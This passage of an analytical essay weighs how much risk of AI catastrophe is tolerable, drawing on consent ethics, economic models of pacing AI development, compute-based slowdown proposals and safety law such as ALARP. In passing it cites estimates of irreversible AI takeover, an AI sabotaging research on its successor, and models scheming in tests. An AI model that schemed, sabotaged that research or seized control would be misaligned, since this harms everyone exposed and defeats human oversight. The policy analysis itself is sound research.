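If the Faust parameter is a matter of individual judgement, Aaronson's 2% cannot determine how much risk other people should have to accept. A heart patient chooses her own operation after a doctor explains the danger, whereas in Bostrom's models a single planner chooses for everybody by adding up their expected years of life. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and he sees this omission as a sign of a shockingly elitist attitude.

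Häggström also doubts that people's wishes resemble the planner's. He expects the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 is worth taking for a chance to live to 1,000, and would not accept even 1%. Someone might reply that people would agree with Bostrom if they thought it through. Häggström calls that paternalism, and he objects to paternalism that carries a 95% chance of killing the people it is meant to help.

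However, medical consent is hard to extend to a whole society. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would be as unworkable here as it is for driving. Hansson says anything less shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström thinks the closest parallel in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect nearly everyone on the planet.

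He proposes collective consent instead. In 2025, he called for democratic elections in which the campaigns centred on AI risk and voters understood it. He has since asked that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This would be far more legitimate than a decision by a few executives, but a majority can still impose a danger on a minority that refuses it. Such a vote would also leave out young children, who have the most to lose from an early launch according to Bostrom's figures.

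People who are dying now have a claim, because they never agreed to wait for a safer system and a ban might take away their only chance of a cure. Any fair vote would include them. A supporter of haste could therefore ask why only the launch needs consent. But withholding an experimental treatment from someone is different from exposing another person to its dangers. A patient who wants a risky drug can't require her neighbours to take it with her, even if it is her last hope.

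Critics objected that Bostrom's analysis left the decision to a utilitarian planner. He replied that the real outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and he thinks it is more useful to ask what the people involved should push for at the margin. He is probably right about how the decision will be made. But a developer in a badly governed industry still should not leave everyone else out of the decision, just as a surgeon in a badly run hospital still has to ask for the patient's consent.

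## Models of how fast to proceed while the danger is unknown

Using Bostrom's or Binder's formulas requires knowing how dangerous a launch would be and how fast safety work lowers that danger. With a new technology, people usually have to find out both as they go. What they learn is most useful while they can still change course, and how fast they proceed affects how much they learn in time.

### The value of keeping a choice open

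Postponing an irreversible decision has option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good in each of two periods, and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm in each. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 per period. During the first period, scientists will discover whether it is beneficial or harmful, whether or not anyone is using it.

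If people adopt the technology now and can never withdraw it, they can expect 2 units over the two periods. If they wait, they get nothing in the first period and adopt in the second only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 units. If they could withdraw a harmful technology, adopting now would be worth 1 unit in the first period and 7 in the second.

| | Adoption is irreversible | Adoption is reversible |
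|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 2 | 8 |
| Wait one period | 7 | 7 |

The odds and payoffs are the same in both columns, but waiting is better only when people can't undo the decision. In that case, by waiting they give up an expected gain of 1 unit in the first period but avoid 0.3 × 20 = 6 units of expected harm in the second.

This advantage disappears if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Suppose the scientists find the answer only with probability q. Without an answer, people would adopt in the second period anyway and expect 1 unit, so waiting is worth 1 + 6q. That is more than 2 only if q is above one in six.

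As in the example of the five-year wait, the answer also depends on any danger that adoption would remove. If waiting carried a 10% chance of a disaster that adoption would prevent, and the disaster meant a loss of 60 units, waiting would be worth only 7 − 6 = 1, and people should adopt now even though they cannot undo that choice.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, where information arrives as time passes, from learning by doing, where it comes from developing or using the technology on a larger scale. They classify Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) as a model of learning by waiting and a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans on AI adoption as one of learning by doing.

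The scientists in the example learned by waiting, which favoured going slowly. If people can learn only by using the technology, waiting is worth 1 and full adoption is worth 2, but a small release may be better than either. Suppose people start at a tenth of full scale, where the benefits and harms are a tenth as large. The first period is then worth 0.1 on average. In the second period, they expand the technology to full scale if it is beneficial, or remain stuck with it at a tenth if it is harmful. Weighted by probability, the good outcome adds 7 and the bad outcome subtracts 0.6, so the total over both periods is 6.5.

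The small release is a good idea only because it does little harm. If a harmful technology did its full 20 units of damage at any scale, as an escaped virus might, the same release would be worth −4.3, because it would bring all of the danger but at first only a tenth of the benefit.

Learning by waiting therefore favours slower adoption when information will arrive soon and the benefits can be postponed. Learning by doing favours an earlier start, though not necessarily a large one, when limited use teaches people a lot and can do only limited harm. It is a poor reason to hurry when even a trial could be catastrophic.

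Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that the two kinds of learning can depend on each other. A side effect may become visible only after people have used a technology on a certain scale for long enough, so neither a brief large-scale trial nor a long wait without large-scale use would reveal it.

### A speed limit that adapts

Koh and Sanguanmoo use this distinction to study how a regulator should control a firm whose knowledge and motives it cannot see. They make these main assumptions:

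- The technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale makes the benefit or harm greater.
- The firm can increase the scale but can never reduce it.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The firm is at least as eager to proceed as society should be, either because it bears less of the harm or because it captures more of the gains.

The regulator can use taxes, caps or any combination of them. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were developing the technology itself with only its own information, and does not tax the firm below that level. The cap rises faster if reassuring evidence arrives and can stop rising if the evidence is bad.

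They prove that no other policy has a better worst case for society than the adaptive speed limit. A policy's worst case is the lowest expected payoff it could give society, across every way the firm might learn and every degree of eagerness the assumptions allow.

The proof has two parts. First, the firm may know no more than the regulator. In that case, no policy can do better than the regulator could by running the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that.

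The speed limit always does at least as well. If the firm goes up to the limit, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm holds back, it must have bad news or think it worthwhile to keep its options open. Because the firm is more eager than society to proceed, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also strong enough for society.

Suppose a release gives society +10 if it goes well and −20 if it goes badly, while the firm gets +10 or −10. The firm will release if it thinks the chance of a good outcome is above one half, but the release benefits society on average only if that chance is above two thirds. A regulator that puts the chance at 70% will allow the release. If the firm privately learns that the chance is 40%, it will stop, which avoids an expected loss to society of 8. If it learns that the chance is 60%, it will release when it shouldn't, but a regulator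 without that information would also have allowed the release.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend this comparison to many periods by working backwards from the last one. They also prove that, if there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to replace it later. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour to influence them.

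The guarantee protects society from the firm's hidden knowledge and motives, but not from the regulator's own mistakes about the technology. To set the limit, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is bad and a value for each outcome. The model has only one firm, so it doesn't show what to do about a foreign rival that ignores the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

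In an extension of the model, a bad technology can become good over time, for example because researchers make it safer or governments write better laws. Waiting then reduces the danger as well as revealing it, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy.

### When faster progress is safer

Slowing down is less attractive if people are already in danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that many models of growth and catastrophe assume that a society that stops developing is perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, faster progress can lower the total risk. It can bring protective technologies sooner. It can also make people rich enough sooner to spend heavily on safety, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2020. They call the resulting rise and fall in the yearly risk an existential risk Kuznets curve.

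Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing weapons have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year until new inventions make them harmless. If those inventions are 100 years away, the total chance of catastrophe is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the wait is 50 years and the chance falls to about 9.5%.

But new inventions can be dangerous too. Suppose they add a cumulative step hazard of 0.05 at the old speed. If the step hazard is the same at the new speed, the total hazard still falls, from 0.25 to 0.15. If hurrying triples the step hazard to 0.15, the total is 0.25 at both speeds. If hurrying raises the step hazard above 0.15, slower progress is safer.

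In the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration lowers the overall risk unless policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself adds enough danger. They restrict this claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up technology in general, so it gives little support to a company that wants to make AI more powerful faster than anyone can make it safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, but this doesn't show whether AI development is above or below the safest speed.

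### Four ways to slow AI companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, sets out four ways the American government could slow development of the most capable AI. The project is a group of forecasters whose main concern in the paper is existential risk. They call the proposals tentative. Most of the proposals concern compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, do research and serve customers.

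1. Pause all improvements to the most capable models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish most of the safety work.
3. Let companies use only older models for AI research, such as models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
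4. Limit the risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk.

The AI Futures Project would generally start with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, then choose either minimum shares or older models, and eventually move to a limit on risk. The publication requirement is meant to stop companies from disguising other research as safety research, since a company that did so would fund the work alone while its competitors also got the results. But companies might also keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

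The rule about older models has the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development, so people who doubt that this will happen quickly have less reason to oppose the rule. The rule also delays the point at which an AI system could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk limit in principle, because it rewards companies for anything that makes them safer. A company could comply by using a safer method, even one that needed ten times as much compute, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But the assessors' risk estimates would be subjective, companies would press for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can check shares of compute more objectively.

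The forecasters are confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether companies should slow down sharply now. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had taught people a great deal and done no significant harm. By August, the AI Futures Project was citing the hack of the AI company Hugging Face as a safety incident whose details companies should share.

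Governments can prepare before they settle that disagreement. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises them to avoid overregulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. The AI Futures Project recommends trials in which companies devote 5–20% of their compute to safety research. Such preparation keeps options open at a modest cost, provided that governments use it before the irreversible step.

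### What 1% a month adds up to

Under a limit of 1% a month, one company that stayed exactly at the limit would have about a 17% risk of catastrophe over 18 months (1 − 0.99¹⁸) and about 26% over 30 months. If three companies were at the limit and their risks were independent, the totals would be much higher.

| | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 17% | 26% |
| Three companies | 42% | 60% |

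The AI Futures Project chose the 1% figure as an example. It imagines assessors who expect that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. The assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%, and think regulation could reduce it to about 40%. A 40% risk spread over three companies and 18 months is roughly 1% per company per month.

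If regulation stretched the 18 months to 30, however, the average would have to be below 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. To keep it at Aaronson's 2%, each of the three companies would have to average about 0.02% a month. The AI Futures Project would set the monthly maximum above 1%, because it expects less danger in the early months. A monthly limit therefore needs a limit on the total as well.

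### A risk ceiling with a deadline

In Gan's model, a regulator promises that the monthly hazard of losing control of AI will stay below a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The model includes a deadline because slowing down could let a rival catch up, and the deadline covers every level because a rival could overtake at any of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, and Amodei has argued that slower progress could allow a year or two for safety work.

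The company divides its compute among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which protects later models as well as the current one. The hazard at any time is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

so adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the danger from both sources.

The last model is the hardest to keep under the ceiling. In Gan's main scenario, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. Safety research therefore has to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes 5.8 halvings.

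If the company spent all its compute on safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the necessary knowledge would take about 17 months to produce. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so the company has 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, the same knowledge would take about 34 months, and no plan could keep both promises.

Both promises therefore depend on how productive safety research is. If it is very productive, a strict ceiling causes little delay; otherwise the regulator has to accept either more danger or more delay. The regulator must make its promises before it knows how productive the research will be. In Gan's scenario, both promises can be kept only if productivity is at least 57% of his central figure.

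He also describes a policy that keeps both promises when productivity is at least 69% of that figure. For a year, the company stops developing stronger models and spends all its compute on safety. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow its original development schedule, a year late, with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety until development is complete. Gan can't say whether any policy would work if productivity is between 57% and 69%.

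| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research first | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| A year of safety research first | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest policy of this kind | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

Gan mainly compares a risk of 8% under the policy with 75% at full speed, but the 8% figure assumes less productive safety research. This understates the policy's effect in his model, because full speed would be even more dangerous with weaker safety research. At the productivity assumed for the 75% figure, the risk under the policy is 2%.

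Losing 13% of five-year service value is harder on customers than it sounds, because they would get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because compute and capability keep growing, so most of the value comes later. If development took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the loss would be 43%. The policy with the smallest loss begins with only 7.5 months of safety research and lets customers keep some compute afterwards, but it works only if a regulator can rule out any productivity below the central figure.

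### When the ceiling fails

If safety research is weak enough, a ceiling can increase the total risk. Gan simulates a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling and spends the freed compute on safety. When safety research is a quarter as productive as in the central case, development takes up to 52 months longer than usual, and the total risk rises from 75% to 95% because people face the lower hazard for much longer. In the same case, minimum shares of compute lower the risk by about 15 percentage points, since they limit the delay to a year. But if safety research achieves nothing, even the minimum shares raise the risk by about five points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model.

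Staying under the ceiling doesn't guarantee a low total risk either. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a total risk of 1 − e^(−1.476), or about 77%, slightly more than the risk at full speed. The total risk under Gan's policy is only 8% because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. He notes that a budget for the cumulative hazard would limit the total directly but would have the same problem with the deadline.

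Gan also disagrees with Bostrom and the AI Futures Project about when to pause, at least in his main scenario. They think extra time is more valuable late in development, when better AI can help with safety research. Gan finds it best to pause at the start, when a 12-month pause with extra safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. By the end, the models are so dangerous that waiting is itself a serious risk. At full speed, the hazard in the last moments is 1.2 a month, which would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

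This result depends on safety research being equally productive throughout and on everything people learn early staying useful. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. The risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The disagreement depends on whether work on weak models still helps with strong ones. Researchers could partly test this by checking how well methods developed on one generation of models work on the next.

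### Where the numbers come from

Gan based his scenario mostly on the AI Futures Project's judgments and added his own assumptions, and none of the main results is a measurement. The project supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the reduction to 40%, the three companies and the one-year lead. Its forecasters gave the risk figures only as an example and said they were highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe.

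Gan also derives the productivity of safety research from these judgments. He treats the reduction from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the project's guess had been that regulation would reduce the figure to 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give about 3.6% a month, and no policy could meet both his ceiling and his deadline.

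The 75% is also high compared with some other estimates. Gan mentions a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. When he repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the required productivity doesn't change, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the danger were lower and the ceiling stayed the same, both promises would be easier to keep.

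The model leaves out companies that break the rules and rivals that respond to a slowdown. It also assumes that someone can measure the monthly hazard, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet. An assessor who can't tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk can't enforce a 1% ceiling. Over 30 months, a single company would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe at a monthly risk of 1%, and a 60% chance at 3%.

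## How safety law and engineering decide what risk is tolerable

A risk ceiling like the one in Gan's model is useful only if somebody can set it. Lawmakers and engineers have been setting such limits for food, factories and nuclear reactors for decades. Most of their rules forbid very large risks, leave very small ones alone, and require people to reduce the rest as far as is reasonable.

### A ban on every carcinogen

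In 1958, the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new food additives were safe before selling them. Under the law's Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause is a zero-risk policy for this one kind of harm, because it applies regardless of the size of the risk or the benefits of the additive.

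The clause became harder to apply as science improved. In the 1950s, chemists could typically detect a few parts per million of a substance in food, but by the 1980s they could detect parts per billion or less. Toxicologists were also testing many more chemicals by feeding large doses to laboratory animals, and they found that some caused tumours. Foods that had seemed free of carcinogens turned out to contain tiny amounts of them.

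The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It wanted to allow Orange No. 17, a dye whose lifetime cancer risk it estimated at no more than 1 in 19 billion. If everyone alive today used the dye, the expected number of cancers would be less than one. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not approve it, because Congress had allowed no such exception in the equivalent clause on colour additives.

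The Delaney Clause also covered some pesticide residues in processed food. In 1987, the National Research Council pointed out in *Regulating Pesticides in Food* that this could make food more dangerous. A new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk could fail the clause's test, and farmers would keep using an older, worse one. Sunstein describes this problem of risky substitutes. The clause avoided the paralysis he predicts only because regulators had to count cancers from the additive and ignore any harm from doing without it.

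Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996. The new standard requires a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from exposure, and the Environmental Protection Agency generally treats an added lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million as meeting it. The agency must also apply an extra tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data support a different one. The law therefore tolerates small risks but requires more caution when reliable data are lacking.

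The original clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025, the FDA used it to withdraw approval for the food dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that the agency says does not occur in humans.

### Safe without being free of risk

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once had a similar policy for workplaces. If a chemical caused cancer, OSHA assumed that no exposure was safe and set the lowest limit that industry could achieve and afford. It therefore cut the limit for benzene, an ingredient of petrol that can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Most of the evidence came from much higher exposures, and OSHA did not estimate how many deaths the change would prevent.

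The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in a case usually called the Benzene decision. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that Congress had told OSHA to make workplaces safe, and that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". People drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. Before setting a new limit, OSHA therefore had to show that workers faced a significant risk and that the limit would reduce it. Otherwise, Stevens argued, it could impose enormous costs on industry for little or no benefit.

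He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal. He left OSHA to decide where in the millionfold range between these figures a risk becomes significant. He added that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could err on the side of protecting workers.

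Four justices dissented. Thurgood Marshall objected that the ruling makes workers bear the uncertainty when scientists cannot yet measure a danger. Workers exposed to benzene bore it for years, until OSHA estimated the risk and, in 1987, adopted the limit of 1 part per million after all.

### What is reasonably practicable

British law puts more of the burden on the employer. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed, and the Board said it could not reasonably prop up every road. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" means less than "physically possible". An employer has to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must make this comparison before any accident happens and must prove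 the disproportion in court. The Coal Board had not made the comparison, so the miner's widow won.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the duty to employers generally. Regulators call this duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In 1988, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the act in most workplaces, added a framework with three bands of risk. The table gives their boundaries as one person's yearly chance of death.

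| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | In between | In between |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

A tolerable risk can still be large. Someone who spent 45 years in a job with a risk at the workers' limit would have about a 4.4% chance of dying from it. An employer may offer such a job only after taking every reasonably practicable precaution, and the risk is tolerable only because people want the benefits that come with it.

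### The price of preventing an explosion

An invented case shows how the gross-disproportion test works. A chemical plant with 50 workers has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all of them. Each worker's risk is therefore in the tolerable band. A new pressure-relief system would reduce the chance to 1 in 25,000 for the plant's remaining 25 years. The expected number of deaths it would prevent is

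(1/5,000 − 1/25,000) × 50 × 25 = 0.2.

Suppose the value of preventing one death is £2 million, close to the figure British officials use. This figure adds up what people will typically pay for small reductions in risk, across enough people to prevent one death. It is not the price of a particular person's life. The system's safety benefit is then 0.2 × £2 million = £400,000.

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company should buy the system only if it costs less than £400,000. Under ALARP, it must buy the system even at a higher price, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No statute defines gross disproportion, but British guidance has mentioned factors from about 2 to 10, with higher factors for higher risks. With a factor of 3, the spending limit is £1.2 million.

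The company could then add a second system that halves the remaining risk.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an explosion beforehand | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Yearly chance afterwards | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented over 25 years | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Safety benefit | £400,000 | £50,000 |
| Spending limit with a factor of 3 | £1.2 million | £150,000 |

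If each system costs £1 million, the company must install the first but may refuse the second. The workers' remaining risk would then be 1 in 25,000 a year, still 40 times the broadly acceptable level. The company could legally leave it there until a cheaper precaution became available.

The spending limit is proportional to the estimated probability. If the true chance of an explosion were ten times higher both before and after the first system, the limit would be £12 million. A company with poor data could therefore avoid an expensive duty by choosing a low estimate, which is one reason regulators check the estimate as well as the arithmetic.

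### Limits for nuclear plants

Other industries set numerical limits too. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They also report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death per plant-year as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

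The nuclear figures are right, but the unit is wrong. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives them as each individual's yearly risk of death from accidents. If 10,000 people lived near a plant and each faced a risk of 10⁻⁴, one death a year would be expected, whereas a limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per plant-year would allow one death in 10,000 years.

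An individual limit can also allow too high a chance of a large disaster. Suppose a single accident would kill all 10,000 neighbours and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening each year. Each person's risk is half the individual limit. The ONR draft therefore has a separate indicator for accidents that kill 100 or more people, with boundaries at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ a year. The accident in the example would be five times as likely as the upper boundary allows.

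Inspectors use these numbers to decide where to concentrate, but the numbers have no legal force of their own. An old plant may stay open with a risk above the unacceptable level if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably can. Otherwise inspectors should consider shutting the plant down.

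ONR also allows temporary periods of higher risk, such as when workers have to break into an old containment structure to dismantle it. This resembles a step risk, which people accept to end a danger that would otherwise continue. The operator may not justify such a period solely by averaging the risk over a longer time or by saying that the period will be short. ONR warns inspectors about operators who keep extending the period because they have not finished the work.

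### Whether the test has become too cautious

A judge in a later case, *Baker v Quantum*, called the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed asking instead whether a precaution is proportionate to the level of risk. If that meant a factor of 1, the limit for the first system at the chemical plant would fall from £1.2 million to £400,000.

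In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promises to define gross disproportion in legislation. It complains that the nuclear industry has become too cautious, and cites a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

The target is less arbitrary than that comparison suggests. Regulators assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold. At a common estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, 0.02 millisieverts carries a risk of one in a million, which is the broadly acceptable level. By the same estimate, the average dose of 2.6 millisieverts carries a risk of about 1 in 7,700 a year, more than HSE would accept from a single industrial site. Much of that dose is natural, whereas the limits apply to risks that organisations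 impose on people, so the limits can reasonably be lower than the risks people already live with.

The government has a stronger argument when it says that delay does harm. When the government responded, ONR could not consider the wider benefits of nuclear power, such as its effect on the climate, and ministers proposed to change that. An inspector who weighs a precaution only against its cost to the operator will miss the harm from any fossil-fuel plant that runs in the reactor's place. The reforms have been slow, however. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that some clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

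The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a similar change in July 2026. It would replace its requirement that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with a "graded approach to dose management", according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The commission considered naming a dose below which radiation would count as safe, but concluded that the evidence did not support one. It therefore accepts that even small doses may carry some risk, but its proposal would ask operators to do less to limit them.

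### Graded caution in AI rules

Current AI rules follow the same general approach, but mostly without the numbers. In *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. Some failures are unavoidable, and an organisation that tries to prevent them all may have too few resources left for the most serious. NIST asks organisations to give the highest risks the most attention and to document the risks that remain, so that users know about them.

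NIST's framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Where no law or industry standard applies, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable level themselves, and it admits that the framework may not yet work where people cannot settle on one. It comes closest to setting a fixed limit when it advises that development and deployment should stop if "catastrophic risks are present", until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. The word "sufficiently" suggests that this is not a zero-risk policy and that some chance of catastrophe may remain, but NIST does not say how much.

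Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, build on that advice. They want developers of the most capable models to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and check them before deciding whether to proceed to each major stage of development. NIST is now revising its framework. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House has told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but removing them would not settle how much risk is tolerable.

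The European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding. It bans a few uses outright, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposes few duties on many others. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and then to control the risks they cannot eliminate. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

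The Act does not define an acceptable risk, and for most high-risk systems the provider makes the first judgement. The phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, whereas a British employer can refuse a precaution that is far too expensive for the risk it would reduce. Read literally, Article 9 could require a very expensive design change that ALARP would not.

The requirement to judge overall risk is sensible because small risks add up across hazards, as they do across releases. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI risks are hard to add together because they are as different as cyberattacks and discrimination. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

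The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules. The EU's code of practice for them calls for a safety margin in case developers' tests missed a dangerous ability or a safeguard fails. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit this margin and mostly base their limits on what a model can do rather than on the probability of harm.

Some developers also compare a new model's risk with that of existing systems. European transport regulators have a similar principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art. This works if the baseline stays fixed or becomes safer. If each new AI model were allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the one before, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original.

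### When nobody knows the probability

ALARP is easiest to apply when engineers can measure how often something fails. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an AI model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, the model passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. Under the paper's assumptions, an unrepaired crack costs about £49,000 on average, so the two misses average roughly £1,500 per cracked weld, compared with the £350 an inspector charges to check an image.

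They also consider a hybrid, in which an inspector checks only the welds where the model reports serious damage. If cracks are the only defects, the hybrid costs less overall than inspecting every weld when more than 87.2% of them are sound. The calculation is useful because the engineers can keep testing the model until they trust its error rate, and because a single failure does limited damage.

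Neither condition holds for an AI system that might escape human control. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on applying established engineering methods to safety cases for advanced AI, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that if deploying a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, since a developer might deploy the model anyway once further precautions became grossly disproportionate.

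The ALARP principle, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", sets no limit on precautions if the possible loss is infinite. Any reduction in the chance of an infinite loss has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to keep paying for precautions until the risk was zero, which is the policy ALARP was meant to avoid.

Giving the loss a finite value avoids the infinity, but the spending limit is still hard to set. If extinction means eight billion deaths at £2 million each, reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth £160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Reducing it by one in a million is worth £16 billion. If an expert does not know which of these reductions a precaution would achieve, the limit on spending for it is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, even before the expert chooses a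 disproportion factor.

Test results do not easily fill this gap. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement in how models behaved in tests, but it does not show how much the probability of a catastrophe fell, which is the figure required for the ALARP calculation. Ziosi and colleagues add that no relevant historical data exist on loss of control. Developers of advanced AI also lack the settled industry standards that help other companies show they have done enough.

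ALARP can still be useful for cheap precautions. On the same figures, a £10 million safeguard is worth buying if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks the danger is small, but above that threshold, should agree to it. But there must be credible evidence that the safeguard works. Otherwise, a developer would have to buy every £10 million safeguard anyone could imagine.

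Delay is a harder case, because people may die whether a technology is delayed or not. If a technology would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom counts, delaying it by a year would lead to about 62 million deaths, or 0.78% of the world's population. If each life counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points. With a disproportion factor of 3, ALARP would require the delay for a reduction of only 0.26 points.

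The factor is hard to defend here. It makes sense to give workers' lives extra weight against their employer's money, but in this case people would also die during the delay, so lives are at stake on both sides. A defender could reply that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, but that is a moral argument that the calculation cannot settle.

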